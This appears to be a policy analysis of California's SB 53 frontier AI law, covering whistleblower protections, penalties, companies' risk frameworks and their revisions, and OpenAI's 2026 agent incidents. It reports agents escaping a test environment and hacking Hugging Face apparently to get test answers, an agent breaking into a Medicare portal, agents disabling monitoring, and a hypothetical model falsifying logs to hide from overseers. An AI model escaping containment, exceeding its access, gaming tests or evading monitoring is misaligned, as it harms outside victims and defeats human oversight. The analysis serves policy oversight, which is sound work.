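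No official has to approve the redactions. According to the committee, SB 1047 would have let the attorney general request unredacted copies. SB 53 has no such provision. Under the five-year rule, though, the complete text should still exist if a court later orders the company to produce it.

The law also prohibits all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they are following their plans. It applies wherever the company makes the statement, so a misleading interview or blog post could violate it. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an executive's sincere but careless assurance could still be a violation.

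### Employees who report danger

SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not use a contract to stop them from reporting, or retaliate against them for reporting, that the company has violated the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Employees are protected if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report, even if they turn out to be wrong.

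Covered employees may report a problem to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct it, a list that does not include journalists.

Employees who sue over retaliation must first show that their report more likely than not contributed to it. The developer then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. The court may grant temporary relief while the case continues and make the developer pay a winning employee's legal fees.

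Every frontier developer must tell covered employees about these rights, either by posting a notice at work or by sending a written one at least once a year. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. It must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. It doesn't have to share them with an officer or director whom the employee has accused.

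Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticized late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for SB 53's whistleblower protections. One removed contractors, so outside specialists hired to attack a developer's models or check its safeguards are not covered. An engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for safety incidents may not qualify either. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting a violation of SB 53, but that law protects reports of illegal conduct, and a developer can do something very dangerous without breaking any law. The narrow definition matters most in that case, because only employees who meet it have special protection for reporting the danger.

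### Penalties

A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or does not follow its own plan. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold. The law doesn't explain how to count violations. If a developer publishes a transparency report 100 days late, that could be one violation, or 100 violations with a maximum total penalty of $100 million.

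The penalty clause also covers only large developers, so a smaller company that conceals an incident or lies about catastrophic risk violates SB 53 but owes no penalty under the clause. The clause doesn't mention the yearly review either. To penalize a company for skipping one, the attorney general would probably have to argue that the company broke a promise in its own plan or that an unreviewed plan doesn't comply with SB 53. The first argument is much easier to make if the plan sets a specific review date.

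SB 53 leaves other state laws in force, and these may be more useful to the attorney general. In November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over its cybersecurity incidents. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Bonta sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its rules on public nuisance, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). He seeks a civil penalty of only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, but he has also asked the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices and surrender any profits from them, two remedies that SB 53's penalty clause doesn't offer.

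### A year at an invented developer

Suppose a company called Fernhill AI trains frontier models and had revenue of $900 million in 2026. It counts as a large frontier developer throughout 2027, since a company that passes $500 million for the first time gets no grace period. Fernhill finished its last review on September 20, 2026, uses the default schedule for internal-use summaries, and interprets "once per year" as every 12 months.

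Fernhill releases a new model on March 9, 2027. On May 3 it raises the threshold at which it treats a model as dangerous in cyberattacks, which is a material modification. At 2 p.m. on August 10, its engineers discover that a model they use internally has broken into a chemical plant's control system and falsified its activity logs to hide this from Fernhill's monitors. No test was under way, and people near the plant are in immediate danger.

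| Deadline in 2027 | What Fernhill must do | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| January 15, April 15, July 15 and October 15 | Summarize any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| March 9 | Publish the transparency report on the new model, with the four summaries | The public, on Fernhill's website |
| June 2 | Publish the plan as modified on May 3, with a justification | The public, on Fernhill's website |
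| August 11, 2 p.m. | Give warning of the danger at the plant | The police or another suitable authority |
| August 25 | Report the incident | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| September 20 | Finish the yearly review | Nobody |
| October 20 | Publish any material modification made on September 20, with a justification | The public, on Fernhill's website |

The break-in is reportable because the model falsified the logs, deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test and in a way that increased catastrophic risk. If the logs had been accurate and nobody had yet been hurt, the event would not have been a critical safety incident, because a loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or injury. SB 53 would then have required neither the report nor the 24-hour warning, even with lives at risk, because the warning rule also applies only to critical safety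 incidents.

Fernhill might also argue that it reviewed the whole plan when it changed the threshold in May. On that reading, its next review would be due in May 2028, and it could skip the one in September. The law does not rule this out. Since no one outside the company receives notice of a review, the public could not tell which date Fernhill was using.

### The state's own deadlines

California's agencies have yearly duties too. The Department of Technology must make recommendations on the law's definitions every year, with the first due by January 1, 2027. It must consult academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies, and consider thresholds in federal law and international standards.

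The department should also prefer simple definitions that outsiders can verify and that let a company know before training whether the law will cover it. These aims conflict. A company knows its planned computing power early, but outsiders can't easily check it. Outsiders can check revenue if the company publishes its accounts, but revenue indicates little about how dangerous its models are.

Two yearly summaries begin in January 2027. The emergency office must summarize incidents, and the attorney general must send the legislature and the governor an anonymized summary of reports from covered employees. Both summaries must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The attorney general must also protect the employees' confidentiality.

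With so few large developers, the office will find it hard to keep companies anonymous. If it receives only one report in a year, even a general description may identify the company, so the office's first reports may contain little more than totals. They may also omit the best-known event of 2026, the hack by OpenAI's systems, because the law did not cover it.

### Objections to the law's vagueness

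Safety advocates object that developers write their own disclosures and rules. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, points out that no California law sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. In SB 53's findings, the California Legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" because companies' voluntary reports were inconsistent. But the law provides no common format, tests or thresholds, so readers often won't be able to tell whether one company is more careful than another.

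Defenders reply that detailed rules would soon be out of date. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) renews the California Report's case for that approach and treats the level of detail in risk plans as a choice California still has to make when it implements the law. Leaving that choice for later is a reasonable way to begin, but SB 53 gives no agency the power to make rules about what a plan must contain. Legislators even removed a provision in an earlier draft that let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. More detail will therefore have to come from the attorney general's lawsuits, from guidance that companies are free to ignore, or from a new law.

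Companies also have a reason to promise little and keep it vague, since a precise promise is easier to break. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing a model without the required safeguards. OpenAI disputed this. The group could make the accusation only because OpenAI had tied particular safeguards to a particular threshold, and a company with a vaguer plan would have been much less exposed to it.

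Anthropic saw the incentives differently. In a letter supporting the bill, which the committee reproduced, it argued that without SB 53, competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because the law would require competitors to do much of what Anthropic was already doing. But its argument is sound within limits, because every large developer must now have a plan and must say so publicly if it materially weakens that plan. The law does less about a company whose plan was vague from the start, because that plan has nothing specific to weaken.

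The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations told the committee that the law was too vague to follow and too harsh on mistakes. They called terms such as "specific and substantial danger" inherently subjective, objected to a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. They also considered quarterly summaries unnecessary and feared that hackers or foreign governments would steal them from the state. They warned that a developer might not know all the facts of an incident within 15 days.

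The law addresses most of this. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, and developers can amend incident reports. They can also choose another reasonable schedule for the summaries, and the emergency office must restrict access to those summaries. But the legislature didn't grant the 60 days, and the good-faith exception covers only statements, so it would not excuse a late document.

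The groups had a stronger point about models that other companies adapt. They wanted the law to state that a developer isn't responsible for versions that unrelated companies have substantially modified, but the final text doesn't say this. A developer must report incidents "pertaining to" its frontier models. If it has released a model's weights for anyone to download, it may not know whether it must report an incident involving a version that someone else has retrained.

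The law is vague partly for political reasons. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the technology industry lobbied before the changes that weakened the bill. In KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Wiener defended the result, saying he had worked with Newsom on a bill that would be meaningful and that the governor would sign. The need for a signature was a serious constraint, since Newsom had vetoed SB 1047. But the vagueness makes it hard even for legislators to judge how well the law works. In August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

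## What companies published in the first year of SB 53

Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a new document to comply with SB 53 and kept their older frameworks as voluntary policies. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, 13 days before the law took effect. It was the first major AI company to present such a plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28, 2026. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), an Oxford Internet Institute study of twelve developers' public risk plans, lists only the Preparedness Framework for OpenAI in the law's first five months. OpenAI wrote that framework in April 2025, before SB 53 passed, so it wasn't designed to cover the law's ten subjects.

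Other companies revised their existing frameworks. On December 30, 2025, xAI renamed its Risk Management Framework the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, the term used in the statute. Microsoft issued a new version of its framework in February 2026, and Meta did so in April. Google DeepMind also updated its Frontier Safety Framework in April, but does not state whether this is the plan that SB 53 requires. Zhu lists no revision of Amazon's or Nvidia's plan since February 2025. SB 53 does not require companies to register, so outsiders have to work out which ones it covers.

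### Why two documents are different from one

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the risk plan it publishes under the law. A company that also has a voluntary policy can put its most demanding promises there, where breaking them would not by itself violate this requirement. Anthropic announced that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and might go beyond the law or otherwise differ from it. That policy contains Anthropic's conditional promise to delay dangerous models. Unless Anthropic's SB 53 plan repeats the promise, California could probably act on a breach only if Anthropic had also made a false or misleading statement about it.

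The scope of OpenAI's plan under SB 53 is less clear. OpenAI identifies the Frontier Governance Framework as the plan, but adds that this document and the Preparedness Framework "together describe" its practices. It refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how it decides on releases. The attorney general could argue that this makes the appendix part of the legally binding plan.

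If a company's only framework is its SB 53 plan, all its promises are binding, including any it made before the law existed, so its lawyers have a reason to remove some of them.

### OpenAI's plan and the ten subjects

OpenAI wrote its plan to satisfy both California's SB 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice. The table compares the plan with the ten subjects that SB 53 requires it to cover.

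| Subject | What OpenAI wrote | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | International and US government standards "inform" its approach | Little, because OpenAI does not list the parts it follows |
| Thresholds | Three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control | The wording of each tier, but not the test scores that point to it |
| Safeguards | Measures suited to a model's abilities and how OpenAI releases it | Very little, because no tier has a required safeguard |
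| Decision to go ahead | A written justification of why the remaining risk is acceptable | Nothing, unless OpenAI publishes the justification |
| Outside assessors | "We may solicit and obtain input from external experts" | Nothing, because this is not a promise |
| Updates | A review at least every 12 months, and reasons for material changes within 30 days | Whether the reasons appear on time |
| Security | Encryption, approval by several people, logging and outside audits | Whether OpenAI holds the certificates it names |
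| Incidents | A separate response plan for deciding what is reportable | Little, because the framework only outlines that plan |
| Internal governance | Compliance reviews, and board oversight of material updates | Who is responsible, but not whether the reviews take place |
| Internal use | Coverage "in some cases", for the risk that a model evades oversight | Nothing, because OpenAI does not list the cases |

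OpenAI has written something on every subject SB 53 requires, which may be enough to comply, since the law sets no minimum standard. But its most precise promises are about paperwork. The compliance document has tiers similar to the Preparedness Framework's thresholds, but it specifies no consequence for reaching any of them. OpenAI promises only not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, which it doesn't define.

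OpenAI's coverage of internal use appears to have a gap. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it manages any catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. OpenAI covers only the oversight risk, and only in some cases. If an employee could use an unreleased model to design a biological weapon, the statute would cover that risk, but OpenAI's description of its internal process apparently would not.

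Some of the plan is specific enough to test. A model reaches Tier 2 for weapons if it gives people with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021. An outside laboratory could give one group of volunteers the model and another only the older tools, then compare their results on a harmless substitute task. The fixed date is useful because if the comparison group got better tools every year, each new model might look like a small improvement even as the total danger grew.

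OpenAI also does not make it entirely clear which document is its transparency report. It uses that term for its Safety and Security Model Reports, and says it "also" publishes details of its assessments in system cards. California's law requires the transparency report to be public, so if OpenAI published only a system card, the card would have to contain all the required items.

OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the model report for an existing model. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer. These rules come from its European obligations. OpenAI doesn't explain when it would consider a model "substantially modified" under SB 53, although the statute requires it to.

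Google DeepMind counts a new version as substantially modified if it has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, and if Google also believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The second condition weakens the rule, because a version could be far more capable than the last one and still not count if Google remained confident that it was safe.

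### Thresholds and safeguards at other companies

Most companies define their thresholds in words. Google's weapons threshold, for example, covers a model that, in certain "reference scenarios", helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". The framework doesn't describe the scenarios or put a number on severe harm. In April 2026 Google added lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for significant but less than severe harm. Google also sets alert thresholds slightly below the main ones, to warn that a model may cross a main threshold before the next full assessment.

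Google's threshold for the acceleration of AI research used to include a number, for example twice the 2020–2024 rate of progress. Since September 2025, it has referred only to substantial acceleration from historical rates. Zhu notes that Google's announcement described its definitions as "sharpened". Removing the number matters because numbers make it possible to settle disagreements. METR could check Anthropic's acceleration against a threshold of two, but Google's current wording doesn't allow that comparison.

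xAI had one of the easiest rules to check. Until June 2026, it would deploy a model only if the model's dishonesty rate on a public test called MASK was below one in two. That was a very low bar, but anyone with access to the model could have run the test. xAI replaced it with general criteria for acceptable risk "incorporating a margin of security".

Meta's change in April 2026 was more ambiguous. Meta had said it would not release a model that crossed its high-risk threshold. It now allows release if it has strong additional evidence that the safeguards withstand attacks and reduce the risk to moderate or lower. This is a weaker promise, as Zhu concludes, but Meta had also told staff in the old version to reduce the risk to moderate, so the practical difference depends on how much evidence Meta demands.

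According to GovAI, Anthropic promises in its voluntary policy to keep specific safeguards (filters, access controls and security measures) on models that cross its chemical and biological weapons thresholds, whatever its competitors do. Google instead requires a "safety case", an argument with supporting evidence that the risk is acceptable. When reviewing a model that could be misused, Google may conclude that releasing it adds little risk if another company's public model has the same dangerous ability and weaker safeguards.

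### Internal use, outside assessment and security

Google's rules on internal use depend on the type of risk. For weapons and cyberattacks, it requires extra safeguards only when it releases a model outside the company, because it thinks background checks and access restrictions are enough to manage the risk from its own staff. For AI research and loss of control, it also requires a review before "high-risk" internal use, such as building security systems or automating AI research. This rule is more informative than OpenAI's "in some cases" because an employee could recognize a use it covers and report it if no review took place.

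The promises on outside assessment are weak. Google says it "may" involve outsiders where appropriate, and OpenAI says it "may" seek their input. In August 2025, xAI replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, according to Zhu. Anthropic has gone further, but again in its voluntary policy. Since April 29, 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic's choice of reviewers needs the trust's approval, according to Anthropic's log of changes.

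A commitment can become less specific when it moves to a compliance document, as one of Anthropic's did. Until February 2026, Anthropic said in its voluntary policy that it expected independent tests of its security by renowned experts, along with audits of a sample of its controls. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped this. The nearest equivalent Zhu found was in the compliance framework, which describes Anthropic's security controls as "regularly tested and independently reviewed". The new text may describe the same work, but it would also fit a much less thorough review. Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 did not mention the move.

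Google's plan for securing model weights is the easiest to compare with an outside scale because it uses RAND's security levels. Google recommends an enhanced version of level 2 for its misuse thresholds, level 3 for a model that substantially accelerates AI research, and level 4 for one that can do the work of any Google team improving AI at about the same cost. But it can use a model without reaching the recommended level if it judges the model's security adequate, for example because it matches the security others apply to similar models. OpenAI lists its security measures without saying what kind of attacker they should be able to stop.

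The companies also differ in how clearly they say who can approve an exception. Anthropic's voluntary policy names its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer. At Google, an "appropriate governance function" may approve a small release, such as one to a few trusted testers, without a full assessment of the model's dangerous abilities, even if the model has reached a threshold. According to Zhu, an earlier version of Google's framework named three councils instead. OpenAI's compliance document does not name anyone who may waive its rules. It says that the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and otherwise relies on the Preparedness Framework.

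### Revisions during 2026

The table lists the 2026 revisions to American companies' risk plans that Zhu had recorded by September, excluding revisions to Anthropic's voluntary policy. Zhu counts a change as material if it affects what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, how strong it is, what the company discloses, or what follows from a test result. Zhu applies this standard to individual commitments, whereas SB 53 refers to material modifications to the whole plan.

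| Date | Document | Main changes | Published explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Microsoft's framework | 21 material changes, including less frequent discussions of how to improve it | Six-item change log |
| March 2 | Anthropic's compliance framework, version 1.1 | New risk tiers in all four categories | One general reason |
| April 7 | Meta's framework, version 2 | 81 material changes, 57 of them additions | Seven-item change log |
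| April 17 | Google's framework, version 3.1 | 27 material changes, including lower thresholds and stronger security | Six-item change log, mostly without reasons |
| June 8 | Anthropic's compliance framework, version 1.2 | New thresholds for automated research and novel weapons | Brief reasons |
| June 30 | xAI's framework | 44 material changes, of which 24 weakened, removed or moved a commitment | None found |
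| July 24 | Anthropic's compliance framework, version 2 | New threshold for automated research | To match the voluntary policy |

xAI's June revision raises the most serious question about compliance. Zhu looked for a change log, a version history, a post or any other statement from the company about the changes, and found nothing. If SB 53 covers xAI and this document is its risk plan, the company had to publish a justification by July 30. Replacing a numerical limit on deployment with a general standard seems material on any sensible reading. Zhu could have missed a statement, and does not accuse xAI of breaking the law.

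Microsoft's revision shows that a legal minimum can lower a voluntary standard. The company had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, but now promises to do so at least every twelve. Its change log describes this as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", although SB 53 allows companies to review their plans more often. Microsoft also doesn't say in this explanation that the discussions will become less frequent.

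Anthropic gave a very short reason for each of its changes. In March it revised the tiers for every category of risk "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments", a reason that could justify almost any change, whether stricter or looser. The version numbers are also a poor guide to the size of a change. This broad revision became version 1.1, while a July change to one threshold and some minor corrections became version 2.

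Readers could not compare all the versions themselves, because Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier ones from its website by the time Zhu collected the documents. For most revisions of its voluntary policy, the company publishes a marked-up copy that shows every change in wording, so changes to that policy are easier to check than changes to the plan that Anthropic must follow by law.

Anthropic changed the definition of its research threshold in its voluntary policy on July 8, but did not change it in its compliance framework until July 24. During those 16 days, a model could have crossed the threshold in one document but not the other. METR considers it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold in its voluntary policy by July 15. To check whether it had also crossed the legally binding threshold in the compliance framework, an outsider would need version 1.2 of the framework,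 which Anthropic had taken down.

### How much of the change companies disclosed

Anthropic predicted, when it announced its compliance framework, that under SB 53 companies' safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". Zhu's study is the closest thing to an independent test of that prediction. Zhu examined eight revisions from 2024 to 2026 for which the company had published some account of what changed. For each altered commitment, Zhu asked whether someone reading only that account would know that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

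Of 392 material changes, the companies clearly identified 140, or 36%. They mentioned another 134 vaguely, as Microsoft did with its "update cadence", and left out 118. Microsoft clearly identified the smallest share of its changes, 3 of 21, and Google the largest, 14 of 27 in its April 2026 revision. In that revision, Google strengthened ten commitments and weakened six, but it did not clearly identify any of the six in its change log.

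The companies as a group showed the same tendency, failing to clearly identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52% of those that strengthened one. They omitted the two kinds at about the same rate (33% and 30%), so the difference is mostly that they described the weakening changes more vaguely. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide these changes. The people who write change logs may pay more attention to the new measures they have worked on.

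SB 53 has not obviously made companies clearer about what they revise. Companies did not clearly identify 60% of the changes in three revisions before 2026 and 67% in five afterward. This is weak evidence about the law, because the later group includes Anthropic's voluntary policy and a revision by Naver, a South Korean company. Google, Meta and Microsoft alone did not clearly identify 85 of 129 changes, or 66%, according to Zhu's figures. That percentage is not a rate of noncompliance, because SB 53 requires companies to justify material modifications, not to list every change.

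Companies may have stopped changing published frameworks without changing the version label. Zhu found nine cases of this. Most of the edits were trivial, but in March 2025 Meta deleted a few words, and its framework no longer covered models that only matched the most advanced ones. All nine cases date from before 2026, but newer documents have had less time to be replaced, so this may not last.

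The study has important weaknesses. Anthropic is one of the companies studied, and its model Claude classified the changes first. Zhu then settled the disputed cases, and no other person classified the changes independently. When two other Claude models classified a sample, their agreement with Zhu on whether a company had described a change clearly, vaguely or not at all was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. But they agreed with Zhu in 94% of cases on whether the company had mentioned the change at all. The finding that companies omit many changes is therefore more reliable than the exact percentage of changes they describe clearly.

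### The first annual reviews

OpenAI has given the clearest date for its first annual review. It promises to assess its compliance framework at least once every 12 months from the date SB 53 took effect, which makes the first assessment due by January 1, 2027. Because the promise is in its legally binding plan, missing the date would give the attorney general a straightforward case. OpenAI also promises to write a plan to correct any failure to follow the framework, but only for the European Code.

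At least once a year, Google promises to review whether its framework is adequate and whether the company is following it. It promises an earlier review if it has reason to think either is not the case. If the companies count from their last revisions, Google's next review is due by April 17, 2027, and Microsoft's 12-month limit runs out in February 2027. Neither schedule would extend SB 53's own deadline at the end of 2026.

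Anthropic changed its compliance framework three times in the first seven months of 2026, so it has clearly re-examined parts of the framework. But neither its change log nor Google's describes any of the year's revisions as the result of an annual review. Either company may have finished its first review without announcing it, which SB 53 allows.

### What the public cannot see

SB 53 requires a developer to describe and justify what it redacts from a published document. Companies can avoid much of this by writing a less detailed document. OpenAI's framework has no marked redactions, but the company describes it as the public summary of the Safety and Security Framework it maintains for the European Code. Californian readers do not learn what the summary leaves out or why. OpenAI could argue that the summary is its complete plan under California law and that it therefore has no omissions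 to explain.

The public also cannot see most of the evidence behind companies' decisions. OpenAI decides in advance which test results indicate that a model may have reached a new tier, but does not list them in its framework. Google's framework does not give its alert thresholds. A company could lower standards set in an unpublished document without having to change its plan or the plan's change log.

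The internal-use summaries are confidential, so outsiders don't know which companies have submitted them, on what schedule, or what risks they describe. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if nobody outside can check its reports. But it argues that developers have only a weak incentive to mislead, because the reports create a written record that officials can use if the claims turn out to be false.

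That argument holds only if someone discovers the truth. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement relies on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. These are least likely to reveal a violation when only a company's employees have used the model.

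Companies could publish redacted versions of the summaries, as *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* suggests. They already have to write the originals, so the extra work should be modest, though the paper does not estimate it. Even a heavily redacted version would show the public that a company had assessed the models it was using internally, and when.

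## OpenAI's 2026 incidents as a test of disclosure

Outsiders first tested SB 53 on OpenAI five weeks after the law took effect, by comparing the company's risk plan with its report on a new model. A harder test came in the summer, when OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) broke into other organizations' computers. The break-ins began in the company's research operations, about which SB 53 requires almost no public disclosure.

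### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on February 5, 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model the company had treated as having High capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out because the model was the first to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests.

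OpenAI applied safeguards against hackers who might misuse GPT-5.3-Codex, as its framework requires at that level. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by February 10 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing the model without a different set of safeguards. Those safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its own abilities.

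OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify the point in the system card. OpenAI interprets the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when High cybersecurity ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgment that the model lacked this autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it.

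The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

OpenAI could not be sure whether the model was dangerous at hacking or capable of long-range autonomy. It assumed that the model was dangerous at hacking but lacked long-range autonomy. Treating the two abilities differently is partly defensible, because the hacking tests had come out positive and the autonomy tests apparently had not. But OpenAI announced its reading of the rule in the same document as the model that depended on it, so nobody outside the company could have challenged that reading in time.

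The allegation has no known outcome. OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied with SB 53, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

A similar accusation would be harder to make today. The compliance framework OpenAI published in May is vaguer, so the attorney general would have to rely on the Preparedness Framework and show that it was still legally binding.

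### When the public learned about the agents

Between July and October, OpenAI, the Australian government and victims of OpenAI's agents disclosed a series of incidents. The table shows how long the main ones took to become public.

| Incident | When it happened | When authorities learned of it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at an Australian Medicare portal | June 19, Australian time | September 10, by email | September 24 |
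| Attack on Hugging Face | July, over about two and a half days | No date given | July 16 from Hugging Face, July 21 from OpenAI |
| All 27 incidents that OpenAI had disclosed, by the state's count | No dates given | No dates given | By November 16 |
| Agents disabling OpenAI's monitoring | No date given | No date given | October |

### The Medicare portal

An agent that was researching medical spending for OpenAI tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The article draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in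 November.

OpenAI did not notice the break-in when it happened. Its security team had documented it by August 12, nearly eight weeks later, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, another four weeks after that. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating and send a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The blog also reported that the model had reached four government systems in all.

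OpenAI sent its notice to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody read it until the next afternoon. The company wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials, and offered to brief the agency.

The Australian government was slow too. The prime minister's office and the main cybersecurity officials learned of the break-in nine days after OpenAI's email, and staff worried that the company might announce it before the government was ready. On September 24, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the government had made the break-in public. That day, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reported Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's complaint that OpenAI had taken "way too long".

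California's 15-day deadline would have been much shorter than the four weeks OpenAI took after documenting the break-in. But the deadline runs from discovery, so it would not have shortened the eight weeks before that. A developer with poor monitoring therefore has longer after an incident to report it than one that spots the problem immediately.

A report to California's Office of Emergency Services also would not have reached Australia automatically. SB 53 does not require a developer to notify an organization its model has broken into, unless there is an imminent danger to life and that organization is the appropriate authority to warn.

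### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and put them in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test.

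Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help. It announced the breach days later, on July 16, before OpenAI had publicly connected the attack to its own test. OpenAI took responsibility on July 21, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). A day earlier, the company had disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped a test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site, KQED reported. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities about the Hugging Face breach.

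SB 53 would have required at most a confidential report within 15 days. OpenAI's announcement on July 21 was public and came sooner than that deadline.

Still, the first announcements were incomplete. According to Xinhua, OpenAI acknowledged in a longer report on August 26 that its models had also compromised parts of the company's own research systems. Hugging Face said that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, while OpenAI said that the incident had not affected customer data. These statements are consistent only if OpenAI meant its own customers. The state later said that about 700 agents were involved in the attack.

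### Which incidents SB 53 covered

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident under SB 53 require actual harm. Nobody is known to have been hurt in the Medicare or Hugging Face break-ins, and the known damage is far below $1 billion. So the break-ins could qualify only as the fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring.

The Medicare break-in almost certainly did not qualify. The agent got past the Australian government's security, but there is no public evidence that it deceived OpenAI. The company missed the activity for weeks, but that can easily happen even when a model doesn't try to hide its actions.

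Whether SB 53 required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face attack is less clear than most reports suggest. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes the attack as triggering no disclosure rule, and KQED reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the definition, which a California State Assembly analysis restates, excludes only "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", where the behavior is deceiving the developer. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, and had not asked the models to leave the test environment.

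In an earlier test at Anthropic, according to KQED, a researcher challenged an early version of the company's Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, and then found a way to reach the wider internet. The exclusion would probably cover the escape that the researcher asked for, but it may not cover what the model did afterward or what OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face.

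The state would also have to show that OpenAI's models had used "deceptive techniques" against the company and that this demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that escapes through a software flaw defeats a control but does not necessarily deceive anyone. If the agents had also hidden their activity from OpenAI's monitors, the company would have had trouble explaining why it did not need to report the attack, because hundreds of agents working together against another company are fairly strong evidence of increased risk. If the agents merely went unnoticed, OpenAI probably had no duty to report.

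The strongest candidate for a mandatory report has had less attention. According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, the company published research finding that AI models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

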